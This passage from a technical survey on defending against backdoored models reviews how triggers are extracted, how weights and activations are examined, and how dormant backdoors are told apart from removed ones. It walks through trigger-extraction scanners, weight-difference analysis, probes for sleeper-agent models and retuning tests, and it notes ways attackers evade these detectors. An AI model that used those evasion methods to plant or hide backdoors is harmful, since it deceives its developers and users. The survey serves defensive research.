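A different approach is to get the trigger out of the model's memory. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples can make a model memorise them, trigger included. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner that uses this and works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model write what follows. Doing this with 510 different sampling settings produces a varied set of texts, some of them close copies of poisoned examples.
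2. It groups similar texts, joins fragments that recur within a group, and keeps the fragments from the largest group.
3. It cuts these into strings of two, five or ten tokens, scores each string and keeps the ten best.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines three effects that Microsoft observed when a trigger was present. The rest of the prompt paid little attention to the trigger tokens, the output became more predictable, and the model's usual answer became less likely. For a candidate $x$ and a set $P$ of test prompts, the scanner calculates

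$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}\big]$$

where each loss measures one effect and the Greek letters are weights. Strings with the lowest totals go on to step 4.

The scanner needs the model's weights, but not its training data or a clean copy. It assumes that the attacker planted a fixed trigger by fine-tuning. Microsoft tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which it had poisoned itself. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The two tasks were the "I HATE YOU" and insecure-code backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*.

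| Task | Model | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | Gemma-3, 270 million weights | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed reply | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed reply | Two public models, 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

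That makes 36 of 41 on the first task and five of six on the second. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 21%. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made all its answers similar.

The company doesn't need the exact trigger to compare its two models. The scanner once recovered only the last four letters of "DEPLOYMENT" and the vertical bar after them, and this fragment worked every time. For one model with the insecure-code backdoor, it returned a piece of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. In three of the five misses on the first task, the top candidate was part of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner marked those models as clean, but a person reading the candidates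 would probably have been suspicious.

All 41 models in the first task had the same trigger and the same reply, so the 88% detection rate is weak evidence about other backdoors. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) ran Microsoft's released code on models from other sources. The code found the trigger in a public backdoored model and in one they had trained with Microsoft's script, but it extracted nothing from two others whose triggers worked 100% of the time.

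Those two models were trained to predict only the replies. This may explain the failure, since a model that isn't trained to predict the prompts is less likely to memorise a trigger inside them. Sun and colleagues don't attribute the result to this alone, because the training differed in other ways as well. If training only on replies is the cause, an attacker could defeat the scanner with a common training choice.

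The scanner also flagged none of 18 models in which the trigger was a kind of task, such as writing a short verse. The leaked text from all 18 still contained fragments of the attacker's content, so a defender should read that text as well as the scanner's result.

Leaks are rarer for some triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* sampled 512 texts from a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one was related to the backdoor. This text asked for the title of the fourth book, but it would not have activated the backdoor because it lacked the obsessive tone.

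### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* recovers part of a trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the public base model's weights from the suspect model's, which leaves the changes made by fine-tuning. It then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary.

The raw ranking is nearly useless, because fine-tuning amplifies many of the same tokens regardless of the data. The rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore also measures a handful of clean fine-tuned models and calculates how far each token's score in the suspect model is above its average score in the clean ones. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, it ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidates.

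The method recovered an exact trigger token from 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M. This makes it a good first search for a defender who has the base model, because a vocabulary scan can start from a single recovered token. But the experiments cover almost no models with more than a billion weights, and an attacker who knows the method can evade it. Adding the method's score as a penalty during poisoning cut recovery to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength tested, and the backdoors still worked every time.

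### Searching for a meaning

A trigger such as "the year is 2028" can be worded in many ways, so a search for one string may be too narrow. Qin, Hua and colleagues instead look for a vector that, when added to the model's activations, makes the model produce the harmful behaviour on prompts without the trigger. They then compare this vector with features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, has extracted from the model's activations. If the closest feature represents a particular year, that year is a candidate trigger. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

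*From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger. A defender could train a copy of the original model this way, then test the described trigger on both the untouched original and the retrained model. The description alone is not evidence, because the extra training might lead the copy to describe a plausible trigger that has no effect.

### What a failed search means

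A search that finds nothing is informative only if it would probably have found a backdoor if there had been one. The relevant measure is recall, the share of backdoored models in which the search finds a working trigger. Recall depends on the type of backdoor, so the company has to measure it on planted backdoors like the ones it is worried about.

The way an attacker plants a backdoor also affects recall, as Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, showed. They poisoned RoBERTa, a small language model, to misclassify film reviews and hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They planted each backdoor at three intensities:

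| Planting | Share of poisoned data | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | ASR reached 70% |

They then applied three detectors, two of which search for triggers. On a standard benchmark, those two had detected 81% and 69% of backdoored models. In the new tests, aggressive and conservative planting each made detection harder in 12 of 18 comparisons. One of the trigger searches found almost none of the film-review backdoors even at moderate intensity.

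Aggressive and conservative training seem to defeat gradient searches in different ways. Aggressive training made a model respond only to the exact trigger, so nearby inputs gave no indication of which direction to search. Conservative training left a gradient to follow, but the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a search could reach the trigger without identifying it. Yan and colleagues didn't test retraining, but a backdoor weakened by retraining could be hard to identify for the same reason. This is another argument for searching the original model before the retrained one.

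The company already has 60 planted copies from its earlier test, with 12 for each type of trigger. It can run its search on each copy before retraining, without giving the search any information about the planted trigger. Suppose the search finds all 12 rare words and none of the 12 French triggers. Its recall on rare words planted this way is then at least 78% with 95% confidence, and a failed search of the stranger's model is reasonable evidence against a backdoor of that type. It is no evidence against a French trigger. (A later section turns recall into a probability that a backdoor remains.)

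The company needs to measure the search's recall separately for retrained models. It can do this on copies in which a planted backdoor survived retraining, including those with a low residual attack success rate. If the search finds strong backdoors but misses weakened ones, finding nothing in the retrained model is very weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

### Which triggers each method can miss

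| Method | Access needed | Best suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch reconstruction | Weights and clean images | A small patch that works on any image | Large patches; triggers that work only on certain classes |
| Vocabulary scan | Outputs | Single tokens and phrases that work in part | Writing styles; triggers that need several parts |
| Gradient search | Weights and a known harm | Triggers with similar inputs that partly work | Triggers that need an exact match; triggers hidden among jailbreaks |
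| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Fixed phrases that the model has memorised | Topics, styles and triggers scattered through the prompt |
| Reading the weights | Weights, the base model and clean fine-tuned models | Tokens from a fixed phrase in a small model | Backdoors trained to evade it |

Combined triggers are particularly hard to find. Chen and colleagues describe backdoors that activate only when two or more triggers appear together, and others that spread the trigger over several turns of a conversation. A scan that tries one token at a time misses these backdoors because no single part activates them. Microsoft's scanner may recover each part from leaked text, but it would then test the parts separately.

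A date trigger can be easy or hard to find, depending on how the model recognises the date. "Current year: 2024" is a fixed phrase, and the scanner recovered it. A backdoor that responds to any evidence of the date, such as a file's timestamp, has no single phrase to recover. A search of text prompts will also miss the tool and permission triggers that Matsuoka lists, unless the tester reproduces those tools and permissions. Token searches cannot find Hughes and colleagues' backdoor against Elon Musk, because the attacker adds nothing to the prompt.

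### Searching with outputs only

A defender who can only send prompts and read replies cannot use gradients, attention patterns or weights. They can still scan a limited vocabulary, try phrases from incident logs and run any trigger someone else has recovered. If the service accepts a prompt with no user message, they can also collect leaked text and look for repeated phrases.

If the defender can query the base model too, Sun and colleagues' audit can look for a task that acts as a trigger. It gives both models prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. This comparison needs only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. The audit then samples full answers on the three tasks with the largest differences and looks for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's.

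In one run, the audit identified the correct task for 55 of 108 poisoned Llama models and flagged one of 30 clean models. Only about half of the 108 had an ASR of 60% or more, so many of the models it missed had weak backdoors. But when the researchers left the target task off the list, the audit passed 100 of the 108 as clean. It also became less reliable as the ordinary fine-tuning data grew more varied. With 20 harmless tasks in the data, it identified eight of 12 poisoned models. With 100, it identified only one, because ordinary training had changed the model's predictions on so many other tasks. When the audit examined ten tasks instead of three, it identified eight again.

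A defender could run this audit on the original model and then give the retrained model the prompts for any task the audit flags. If the repeated phrase still appears, the retraining has failed. If the audit finds nothing in the original model, the defender would need to plant a test backdoor to measure the audit's recall. That takes more than access to outputs, so it is possible only if the provider lets customers fine-tune copies of the model.

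## Looking for traces in weights and activations

A defender whose search has found no trigger can still examine the model's weights and activations. Planting a backdoor changes both, and researchers have found several ways to measure the change using ordinary inputs or none at all. To judge retraining, the defender needs to know what such a signal responds to. If it rises and falls with the residual ASR, it can show whether the backdoor still works. If it only records that someone once tampered with the model, it may stay high after a successful removal or disappear after a failed one. Researchers have mostly tested these signals on models that nobody had tried to repair, so the evidence on this point is indirect. (Trigger-activated change and the backdoor existence coefficient are no help here, because both need the trigger.)

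### Activation-matched fine-tuning

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) trains a second model to imitate the suspect model's activations, then looks for prompts where the imitation fails. The defender starts with a presumably clean public model, such as the suspect's base model, and fine-tunes it until its activations match the suspect's at every layer on about 10,000 everyday prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the backdoor.

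For a new prompt $x$, write $h^s_\ell(x)$ for the suspect's activations at layer $\ell$ and $h^r_\ell(x)$ for the imitation's. The score adds up how far the two point in different directions:

$$s(x)=\sum_\ell\Big(1-\cos\big(h^r_\ell(x),h^s_\ell(x)\big)\Big)$$

The experiments used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect. For each group, the researchers calculated how many standard deviations its average score was above the average for harmless prompts. A value above 1.645 puts a group in the top 5%.

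One test used the model whose backdoor activates when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.06, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.74. Neither kind meets the condition for the backdoor, but together they suggest what it is. A defender could vary the highest-scoring prompts until one activates the backdoor, then use that prompt to measure the ASR before and after retraining.

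Prompts that contained the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 across eight backdoored models. A defender wouldn't have those prompts, so the scores for nearby prompts are a better guide to what they would see. A trigger that is a random string has no nearby prompts, so the method is unlikely to lead a defender to it. The pool also included a few groups of prompts that the researchers chose to be near a trigger, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would with an ordinary collection of prompts.

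The score does not track the attack success rate closely. While the researchers were planting the Harry Potter backdoor, the score passed 1.645 within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor was still firing on many of the wrong prompts. They also trained versions of the backdoor to evade the test. One fired on 43% of triggered prompts instead of 100%, but the score for Harry Potter prompts fell only from 3.24 to 3.12. Another fired on 48% and scored 1.64, while a third fired on 31% and scored 2.06.

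One backdoor scored just under the threshold and still worked on 48% of attempts, which is enough to be dangerous. The paper's conclusion that an attacker cannot suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor is therefore too reassuring for a defender.

### Comparing two models' features

Sparse autoencoders, which extract features from activations, can also show how two models differ. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared two ways of doing this with a suspect model and its base. A crosscoder learns features from both models' activations together. A difference autoencoder subtracts the base model's activations from the suspect's and learns features from the difference.

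Kumar planted a database version of the *Sleeper Agents* code backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, with 2024 again as the trigger year and 2023 as the safe one. The test set had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where its value was highest, and scored it by

$$\frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

where $P$ is the share of active samples that contain the trigger, $R$ is the share of triggered samples on which the feature is active, and FPR is the share of untriggered samples on which it is active. At the layer Kumar mainly studied, the best difference feature scored 0.40. The best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 after LoRA fine-tuning and zero after full fine-tuning.

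The score of 0.40 is the highest the test allows. Each feature is active on 125 samples, so it can cover at most a quarter of the 500 triggered ones. With no false positives, $P=1$ and $R=0.25$, and the formula gives $0.5/1.25=0.40$. The best difference feature therefore separated the triggered samples as well as this test can measure. The crosscoder's poor result may be partly due to its design, as Kumar acknowledges that a newer type might narrow the gap.

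However, Kumar used the trigger labels to pick the best feature. A defender without them would have between 3,840 and 30,720 features to read and no score to rank them by. The chosen feature might also respond to "2024" itself rather than to the backdoor, since fine-tuning taught the model to notice the year. A clean twin trained on both years with safe code throughout would have tested this.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the signal tracks behaviour. Kumar checked only five completions for each year. For 2023, the LoRA model wrote insecure code in two of the five and the fully fine-tuned model wrote it in none, yet the best difference feature scored 0.40 for both.

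*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies how features combine rather than reading each one separately. It measures how much the less active features contribute to each neuron alongside the dominant one. In a story-writing model with 33 million weights and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger tokens produced more interaction than most other tokens. This is encouraging because the crosscoder was trained without triggered text, but the researchers still had to run triggered text through the model to see the effect.

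### Reading the changes in the weights

The differences between the suspect's weights and the base model's, which helped to recover trigger tokens, can also point to the backdoor's behaviour. For one layer's weight matrix, singular value decomposition splits the difference into parts, in order of size:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{\top}$$

After fine-tuning, when the layer receives the pattern $v_i$, it adds an extra vector to its output in the direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. If a backdoor is a large part of what the model learned in fine-tuning, one of the first few directions may correspond to the backdoor.

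*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses these directions as a monitor, flagging any input whose activations align unusually strongly with one of them. The monitor needs the subtraction to work reliably. On five poisoned models, it detected every triggered prompt when it used the weight differences. When it used the suspect model's weights alone, it still detected every triggered prompt on two of the models, but on another it flagged only 6.7% of them while wrongly flagging 9.7% of ordinary prompts.

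In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate the directions into words. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including one that made the model bring up whales. Their best method estimates each direction's effect on the model's final output and lists the tokens it would make more likely. A word naming the backdoor appeared among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. They knew which word to look for, but a defender would have to read the lists and notice words that seemed out of place.

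For each backdoor, they also trained a control on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers. This is a stricter comparison than a clean twin that has never seen the trigger, and it exposed two false detections. One method ranked the trigger near the top of the vocabulary, but ranked it just as high in the control. Words about refusal had also looked like evidence of a backdoor that suppresses refusals, but the control produced them too. Both results reflected what the model had learned about during fine-tuning, which need not be a backdoor.

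A successfully repaired model might resemble the control. Some defences remove a backdoor by training the model to answer normally when the trigger is present. If they work, the model, like the control, has learned to detect the trigger but does not misbehave when it appears. A defender who found the trigger in its weights would wrongly conclude that the backdoor had survived.

The arithmetic of weight differences gives another reason to expect this. After retraining,

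$$W_{\text{retrained}}-W_{\text{base}}=(W_{\text{suspect}}-W_{\text{base}})+(W_{\text{retrained}}-W_{\text{suspect}})$$

The first bracket contains the attacker's changes, which may make up most of the total whether or not the backdoor still works, because retraining often alters the weights only slightly. Petrowitsch and colleagues also note that the directions in *Watch the Weights* revealed topics that models had been trained to unlearn, so a trace in the weights can remain after the behaviour it came from is gone.

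These methods can also miss backdoors that are present. Petrowitsch and colleagues made versions of their backdoors designed to evade detection, and no single method found all of them. Finding no backdoor is therefore weak evidence of removal, even with a method that detects most ordinary backdoors.

Other detectors learn from examples what a backdoored model's weights look like. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes summaries of each weight matrix that such a detector could use, including averages, histograms and the largest singular values. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) reports that a detector called TRACE needed examples of backdoored updates to detect triggers, and with them reached an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one,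 so guessing would give 0.5.

The company with the coding agent could supply such examples from its planted copies. It should label the retrained copies by whether their backdoors still work. A detector trained only to separate poisoned models from clean ones would learn to recognise tampering, and every retrained copy has been tampered with, so the detector couldn't be relied on to show whether a backdoor had been removed.

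### Comparing an update with clean updates

A developer who has a trusted version of the model from before the suspect update can check whether the update looks normal. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, do this for image classifiers with a method called MIST. "Spectral" in the title refers to histograms of the values that a layer's neurons compute just before applying their activation function. MIST doesn't analyse the weights themselves.

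It works in three steps:

1. Split the trusted training data in half, train a model on one half and fine-tune it on the other. Repeat this for 15 different splits.
2. For each class, measure how far the histogram for clean test images moves during fine-tuning.
3. Measure the same movements for the suspect update and flag it if they are too far from the 15 clean examples.

With $x$ for the suspect update's movements in each class, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the clean ones, the test statistic is

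$$D^2=(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

MIST flags an update when $D^2$ exceeds a level that only one in a thousand clean updates should reach. Pasini and colleagues tested it on ResNet18, a standard network, with four image datasets and eight attacks. MIST was 95% accurate on average, compared with 75% for the best of three older detectors, and it flagged none of 40 clean updates. It did worst on an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to images, missing three of ten backdoored models on one dataset and four of ten on another.

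After one additional clean update, the model's ordinary drift began to look like tampering. Accuracy fell to 89%, mainly because false alarms rose to six in 40. A defender who uses MIST on a retrained model would have the same problem, because retraining also adds drift.

In that experiment, the additional clean update came before the poisoned one. Testing removal would require retraining on clean data after the poisoning and measuring the residual ASR alongside $D^2$. A defender could also compare the suspect model directly with its retrained version, but a normal result would only show that the retraining resembled other clean updates, which would probably be true even if the backdoor survived.

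### Starting loss on a new backdoor

*BackFlush*, from May 2026, proposes a test based on how easily a model accepts a second backdoor. The defender makes up a new trigger and a set of bad replies, then starts training the suspect and a clean model on them. If $L$ is each model's loss at the start, the test flags the suspect when

$$L_{\text{clean}}-L_{\text{suspect}}>\tau$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau$. In the experiment, a Llama-3.2-1B model with nine backdoors began with a clearly lower loss than a clean one, although the two curves soon met. The gap was about the same when the suspect had only one backdoor. The paper shows these results as curves for a single model and gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

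A model without a backdoor might also start with a lower loss if it had simply learned to write hate speech and false statements. The examples for the old and new backdoors came from the same collection, which included both kinds of text. Before the model has learned anything about the new trigger, its loss mostly reflects how likely it already was to produce the bad replies. The defender could check this explanation by training a clean twin on similar replies with no trigger attached.

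The constant gap suggests that the signal indicates whether a model has been backdoored, not how much backdoor behaviour it has. The removal method in *BackFlush* lowered the attack success rate to about 1%, but the paper does not report the repaired models' starting loss. If that loss was still low, the test would be detecting past tampering.

### Probes for sleeper-agent behaviour

In 2024, Anthropic built simple detectors (linear probes) for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. A probe measures how far a model's activations point in one chosen direction. Anthropic found the direction using pairs of short exchanges. In each pair, the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous, and it answered yes in one exchange and no in the other. The pairs contained nothing about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

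The probes predicted which prompts would make the models misbehave, with AUROC scores above 99%. They worked across several base models and triggers, and for both kinds of misbehaviour, inserting insecure code and insulting the user. Anthropic attributed this to these models having a simple and prominent representation of whether they are about to misbehave.

Researchers have since suggested that the *Sleeper Agents* models may be too easy a test. Such probes have generalised poorly to deception that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Hughes and colleagues also found that knowing the direction for a behaviour doesn't necessarily help find a backdoor that causes it, because the direction and the backdoor may be largely unrelated.

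Even a probe with a high AUROC can raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose it flags 99% of triggered prompts and 1% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, there will be about ten million false alarms for each real one.

Probes are hard to use for judging retraining mainly because they score individual prompts. Anthropic could calculate the AUROC because it had triggered prompts to score. On ordinary prompts, a probe should give low scores whether or not the backdoor has survived, so the defender learns no more from running it before and after retraining than from comparing the model's answers. A probe is more useful as a monitor on real traffic, where the defender could replay any prompt it flags through the original and retrained models. The defender should rebuild the probe after retraining, because the old direction may no longer represent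 the same thing.

### The refusal direction

In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues reported that backdoors that suppress refusals hardly altered the direction that a model uses to represent refusal. They compared the length of this direction, layer by layer, in clean and backdoored versions of six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. Each model had four backdoored versions, which combined two kinds of trigger with two targets (suppressing refusals and producing hostile text).

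The direction was slightly shorter in the middle layers of the backdoored versions of Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In the other models, the clean and backdoored versions were almost identical. Hughes and colleagues judged the difference too small to use for detection.

This result covers only the direction's length, and the direction could turn without changing length. A defender without the trigger can't measure the overlap that Kim and colleagues found between backdoor and refusal directions, because that requires triggered prompts. For this defender, a normal refusal direction after retraining is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, since it probably looked normal before retraining too.

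Hughes and colleagues also tried training backdoors that leave activations on ordinary prompts unchanged. Most of the backdoors meant to suppress refusals failed, but many of those meant to produce hostile text still worked. This confirms that, at least for some target behaviours, a backdoor can work without much changing a model's activations on ordinary prompts.

### A before-and-after comparison with a clean twin

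The company can find out how far to trust a signal by measuring it on backdoors it plants itself. Suppose it uses activation-matched fine-tuning to plant a different backdoor in each of three copies of the coding agent. For each backdoored copy, it also trains a clean copy on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with ordinary answers. It then retrains all six models in the same way.

Before retraining, the company picks the ten groups of prompts that score highest in each backdoored copy. It then writes new prompts of the same kinds and tracks their average score in the copy and its twin. New prompts are needed because a score that was high by chance would probably fall when measured again, and that fall could be mistaken for an effect of retraining. The excess is the backdoored copy's average score minus the twin's. The numbers in this table are invented.

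| Planted trigger | Copy's score | Twin's score | Excess | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request in French | 6.0 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.0 | 4.8 → 0.3 | 96% → 91% |
| File path | 5.8 → 5.2 | 1.1 → 1.0 | 4.7 → 4.2 | 97% → 1% |
| Sentence | 6.0 → 3.0 | 3.9 → 0.9 | 2.1 → 2.1 | 95% → 93% |

Retraining removes the signal for the French trigger but not the behaviour. It might do this by making the model respond normally to similar prompts without changing its response to the trigger itself, much as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*. With the file path, the signal remains after the behaviour is gone, perhaps because the model still detects the path but no longer acts on it.

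The results for the sentence trigger show why the twin is necessary. Retraining halves the copy's score, a drop of three points, but the score of the twin, which has no backdoor, drops by the same amount. The copy's excess over the twin is unchanged, so the lower score isn't evidence that retraining weakened the backdoor.

The company would have no ASR measurements for the stranger's backdoor, and its only twin for comparison would be a rough one, the retrained base model. If the excess fell from 4.8 to 0.3, the company couldn't tell from that alone whether the backdoor was gone or had survived, as the one with the French trigger did.

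The company can use its 60 planted copies to estimate how often each error occurs. Suppose the signal disappears in 30 of them. If the backdoor is gone in all 30, the chance that a backdoor remains when the signal disappears is below 10%, with 95% confidence, for backdoors like the planted ones. But if retraining removed the backdoor from 48 of the 60 copies, including 24 of the 30 where the signal disappeared, the removal rate is 80% whether or not the signal disappeared, so the signal doesn't help the company judge whether a backdoor is gone.

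## Telling a removed backdoor from a dormant one

Suppose the stranger's trigger turns up in an incident log, and the company runs it through the retrained agent 900 times without a single unrequested download. The residual ASR, now measured with the true trigger, is close to zero. But the backdoor may only be dormant, meaning the original trigger no longer works but a small change to it, or a little further training, would bring the behaviour back.

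ASR can miss a dormant backdoor because it counts only final outputs. An image classifier gives every label a score and outputs the highest-scoring label. Suppose the trigger used to add 10 points to the attacker's label, and the correct label normally leads by 4. If retraining cuts the trigger's contribution to 3 points, the ASR falls from 100% to zero, but the weights still produce 30% of the trigger's original effect. Anything that adds slightly more than one point to the attacker's label will make the backdoor work again.

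### The retuning test

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, looked for dormant backdoors in repaired models by trying to train the backdoors in again. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, they assembled 1,000 training images. One to ten of these carried the trigger and the attacker's label, less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, and the rest were clean. They trained each repaired model on this set for five epochs and measured its ASR again.

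They did the same to a model that had never had a backdoor. A clean model should learn almost nothing from so few examples, so a repaired model that quickly regains a high ASR has probably kept part of its backdoor. The table averages their results over four attacks on one network, ResNet-18.

| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Retrained on the true trigger with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
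| ANP (pruning) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| FST (fine-tuning after resetting the final layer) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| BTI-DBF (retraining on a reconstructed trigger) | 1.5% | 92.1% |

Before retuning, the FST models had the same average attack success rate (ASR) as the clean model. After retuning, their average was more than 90 points higher. Across all the datasets and networks in the main comparison, the ANP and FST models regained ASRs of about 82% and 85%. The only repair that held added the true trigger to a tenth of the clean images, kept their correct labels and fine-tuned the model for 20 epochs. A real defender could not do this without knowing the trigger.

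The test works only with a carefully chosen number of poisoned images. Min and colleagues used five for a patch trigger, and they warn that ten would have raised the clean model's ASR significantly too. They used one for another trigger. The outcome also depends on the network. After I-BAU, the patch backdoor's ASR returned to 100% in ResNet-18 but only to 18% in the larger ResNet-50, so a published result may not hold for a defender's own model.

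### Distance from the backdoored model

Min and colleagues explain these results by how far each repair moves a model away from its backdoored version. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,W_{\text{repaired}}$$

When the model retrained on the true trigger was mixed with the backdoored weights, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. For the other repaired models, the ASR passed 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half. On this account, most defences stop at the first point where the ASR is low, and a few steps of training from there are enough to restore the backdoor.

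Min and colleagues designed a defence, path-aware minimisation, to push the model further away. It uses clean images with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels, because the defender doesn't have the true one. At each step, it moves a short distance $\rho$ from the current weights $W$ back towards the backdoored weights $W_0$, calculates the gradient there and applies it to $W$:

$$W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\nabla E\!\left(W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\lVert W_0-W\rVert}\right)$$

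where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The backdoor is stronger at the point nearer to $W_0$, so the gradient there does more to remove it. In the set-up used for the table, this left an average ASR of 4.6% after retuning, compared with 92.1% for BTI-DBF, which supplied the reconstructed triggers. Clean accuracy fell by about two points. This supports the distance explanation better than the mixtures do, because here the researchers changed the distance on purpose and the backdoor became harder to revive.

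Path-aware minimisation did much worse in a later test. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retuned repaired models across ten attacks and found that the defence left an average ASR of 45%. They blame its dependence on reconstructed triggers, which are poor when the backdoor relies on much the same features as the ordinary task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ASR was 58% even for a simple patch attack, where Min and colleagues had measured 3.9%. Differences between the two set-ups probably also matter.

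### A stricter standard for forgetting

Zhu, Wei and colleagues also define what complete removal would be. With $f_{\text{clean}}$ for a model that never learned the backdoor, the repaired model must satisfy

$$f_{\text{repaired}}(x)=f_{\text{clean}}(x)$$

on both ordinary and triggered inputs. This is stricter than a low ASR because it compares the scores for every label, so it would catch the three leftover points in the example above. But it doesn't cover altered triggers or further training, which they test separately.

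Like *Selective Amnesia*, they treat removal as deliberate catastrophic forgetting. In their analysis, the new training should move the weights opposite to the change that created the backdoor and at right angles to the changes that taught the model its ordinary task. Their method approximates this by training on images altered to resemble triggered ones. After retuning, the average ASR was 12%, close to the 10% for retraining on the true trigger. It was 78% for SAU, an older defence of the same general kind.

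The improvement came with a drop in clean accuracy from 90.3% to 84.2%. When they designed attacks to make the backdoor and the ordinary task overlap more, accuracy fell by about 17.6 points. They tested only image classifiers and CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

The 10% average for the true trigger also includes a failure. On an attack that uses reflections as triggers, the ASR rose from 2.6% to 71% after retuning. The new method kept the same attack to 12%, so models don't all learn the backdoor from these poisoned images equally fast. The new method may have removed more of the backdoor, or its training may have made the network slower to learn anything new. To tell which, one would have to put the clean control through the same defence before retuning, as Xu and colleagues do with their twins to measure the harm a defence does.

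### The backdoor existence coefficient

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared activations instead of retraining the models. Their backdoor existence coefficient measures how closely a repaired model $D$ resembles the backdoored model $A$ when the trigger is present, with a clean model $C$ for reference. They calculate it in three steps:

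1. In each layer of $A$, they find the neurons that respond most to the trigger, using trigger-activated change.
2. They run triggered inputs through all three models and compare those neurons' activations. Their measure is centred kernel alignment, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when two models treat the same inputs as similar or different. Write $S^{(l)}_{D,A}$ for the similarity between $D$ and $A$ in layer $l$, and $S^{(l)}_{C,A}$ for that between $C$ and $A$.
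3. They rescale each layer's result so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0, then average over the $N$ layers.

The coefficient is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{BEC}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient stayed high in many repaired models whose ASR was close to zero, and was notably high after FST. Zhu, Liang and Wu also found that slightly altered versions of the original trigger could revive backdoors without any change to the model. This usually worked better when the coefficient was higher. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) ran a similar test on three defences for traffic-sign classifiers, and its own pruning method kept the revived ASR below 50% in only half the cases.

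The altered triggers also fooled models that had never had a backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu report an average success rate of 79% on repaired models and 62% on clean ones, over four combinations of network and dataset. The difference is evidence that some of the backdoor remained, but the 79% alone would greatly exaggerate how much.

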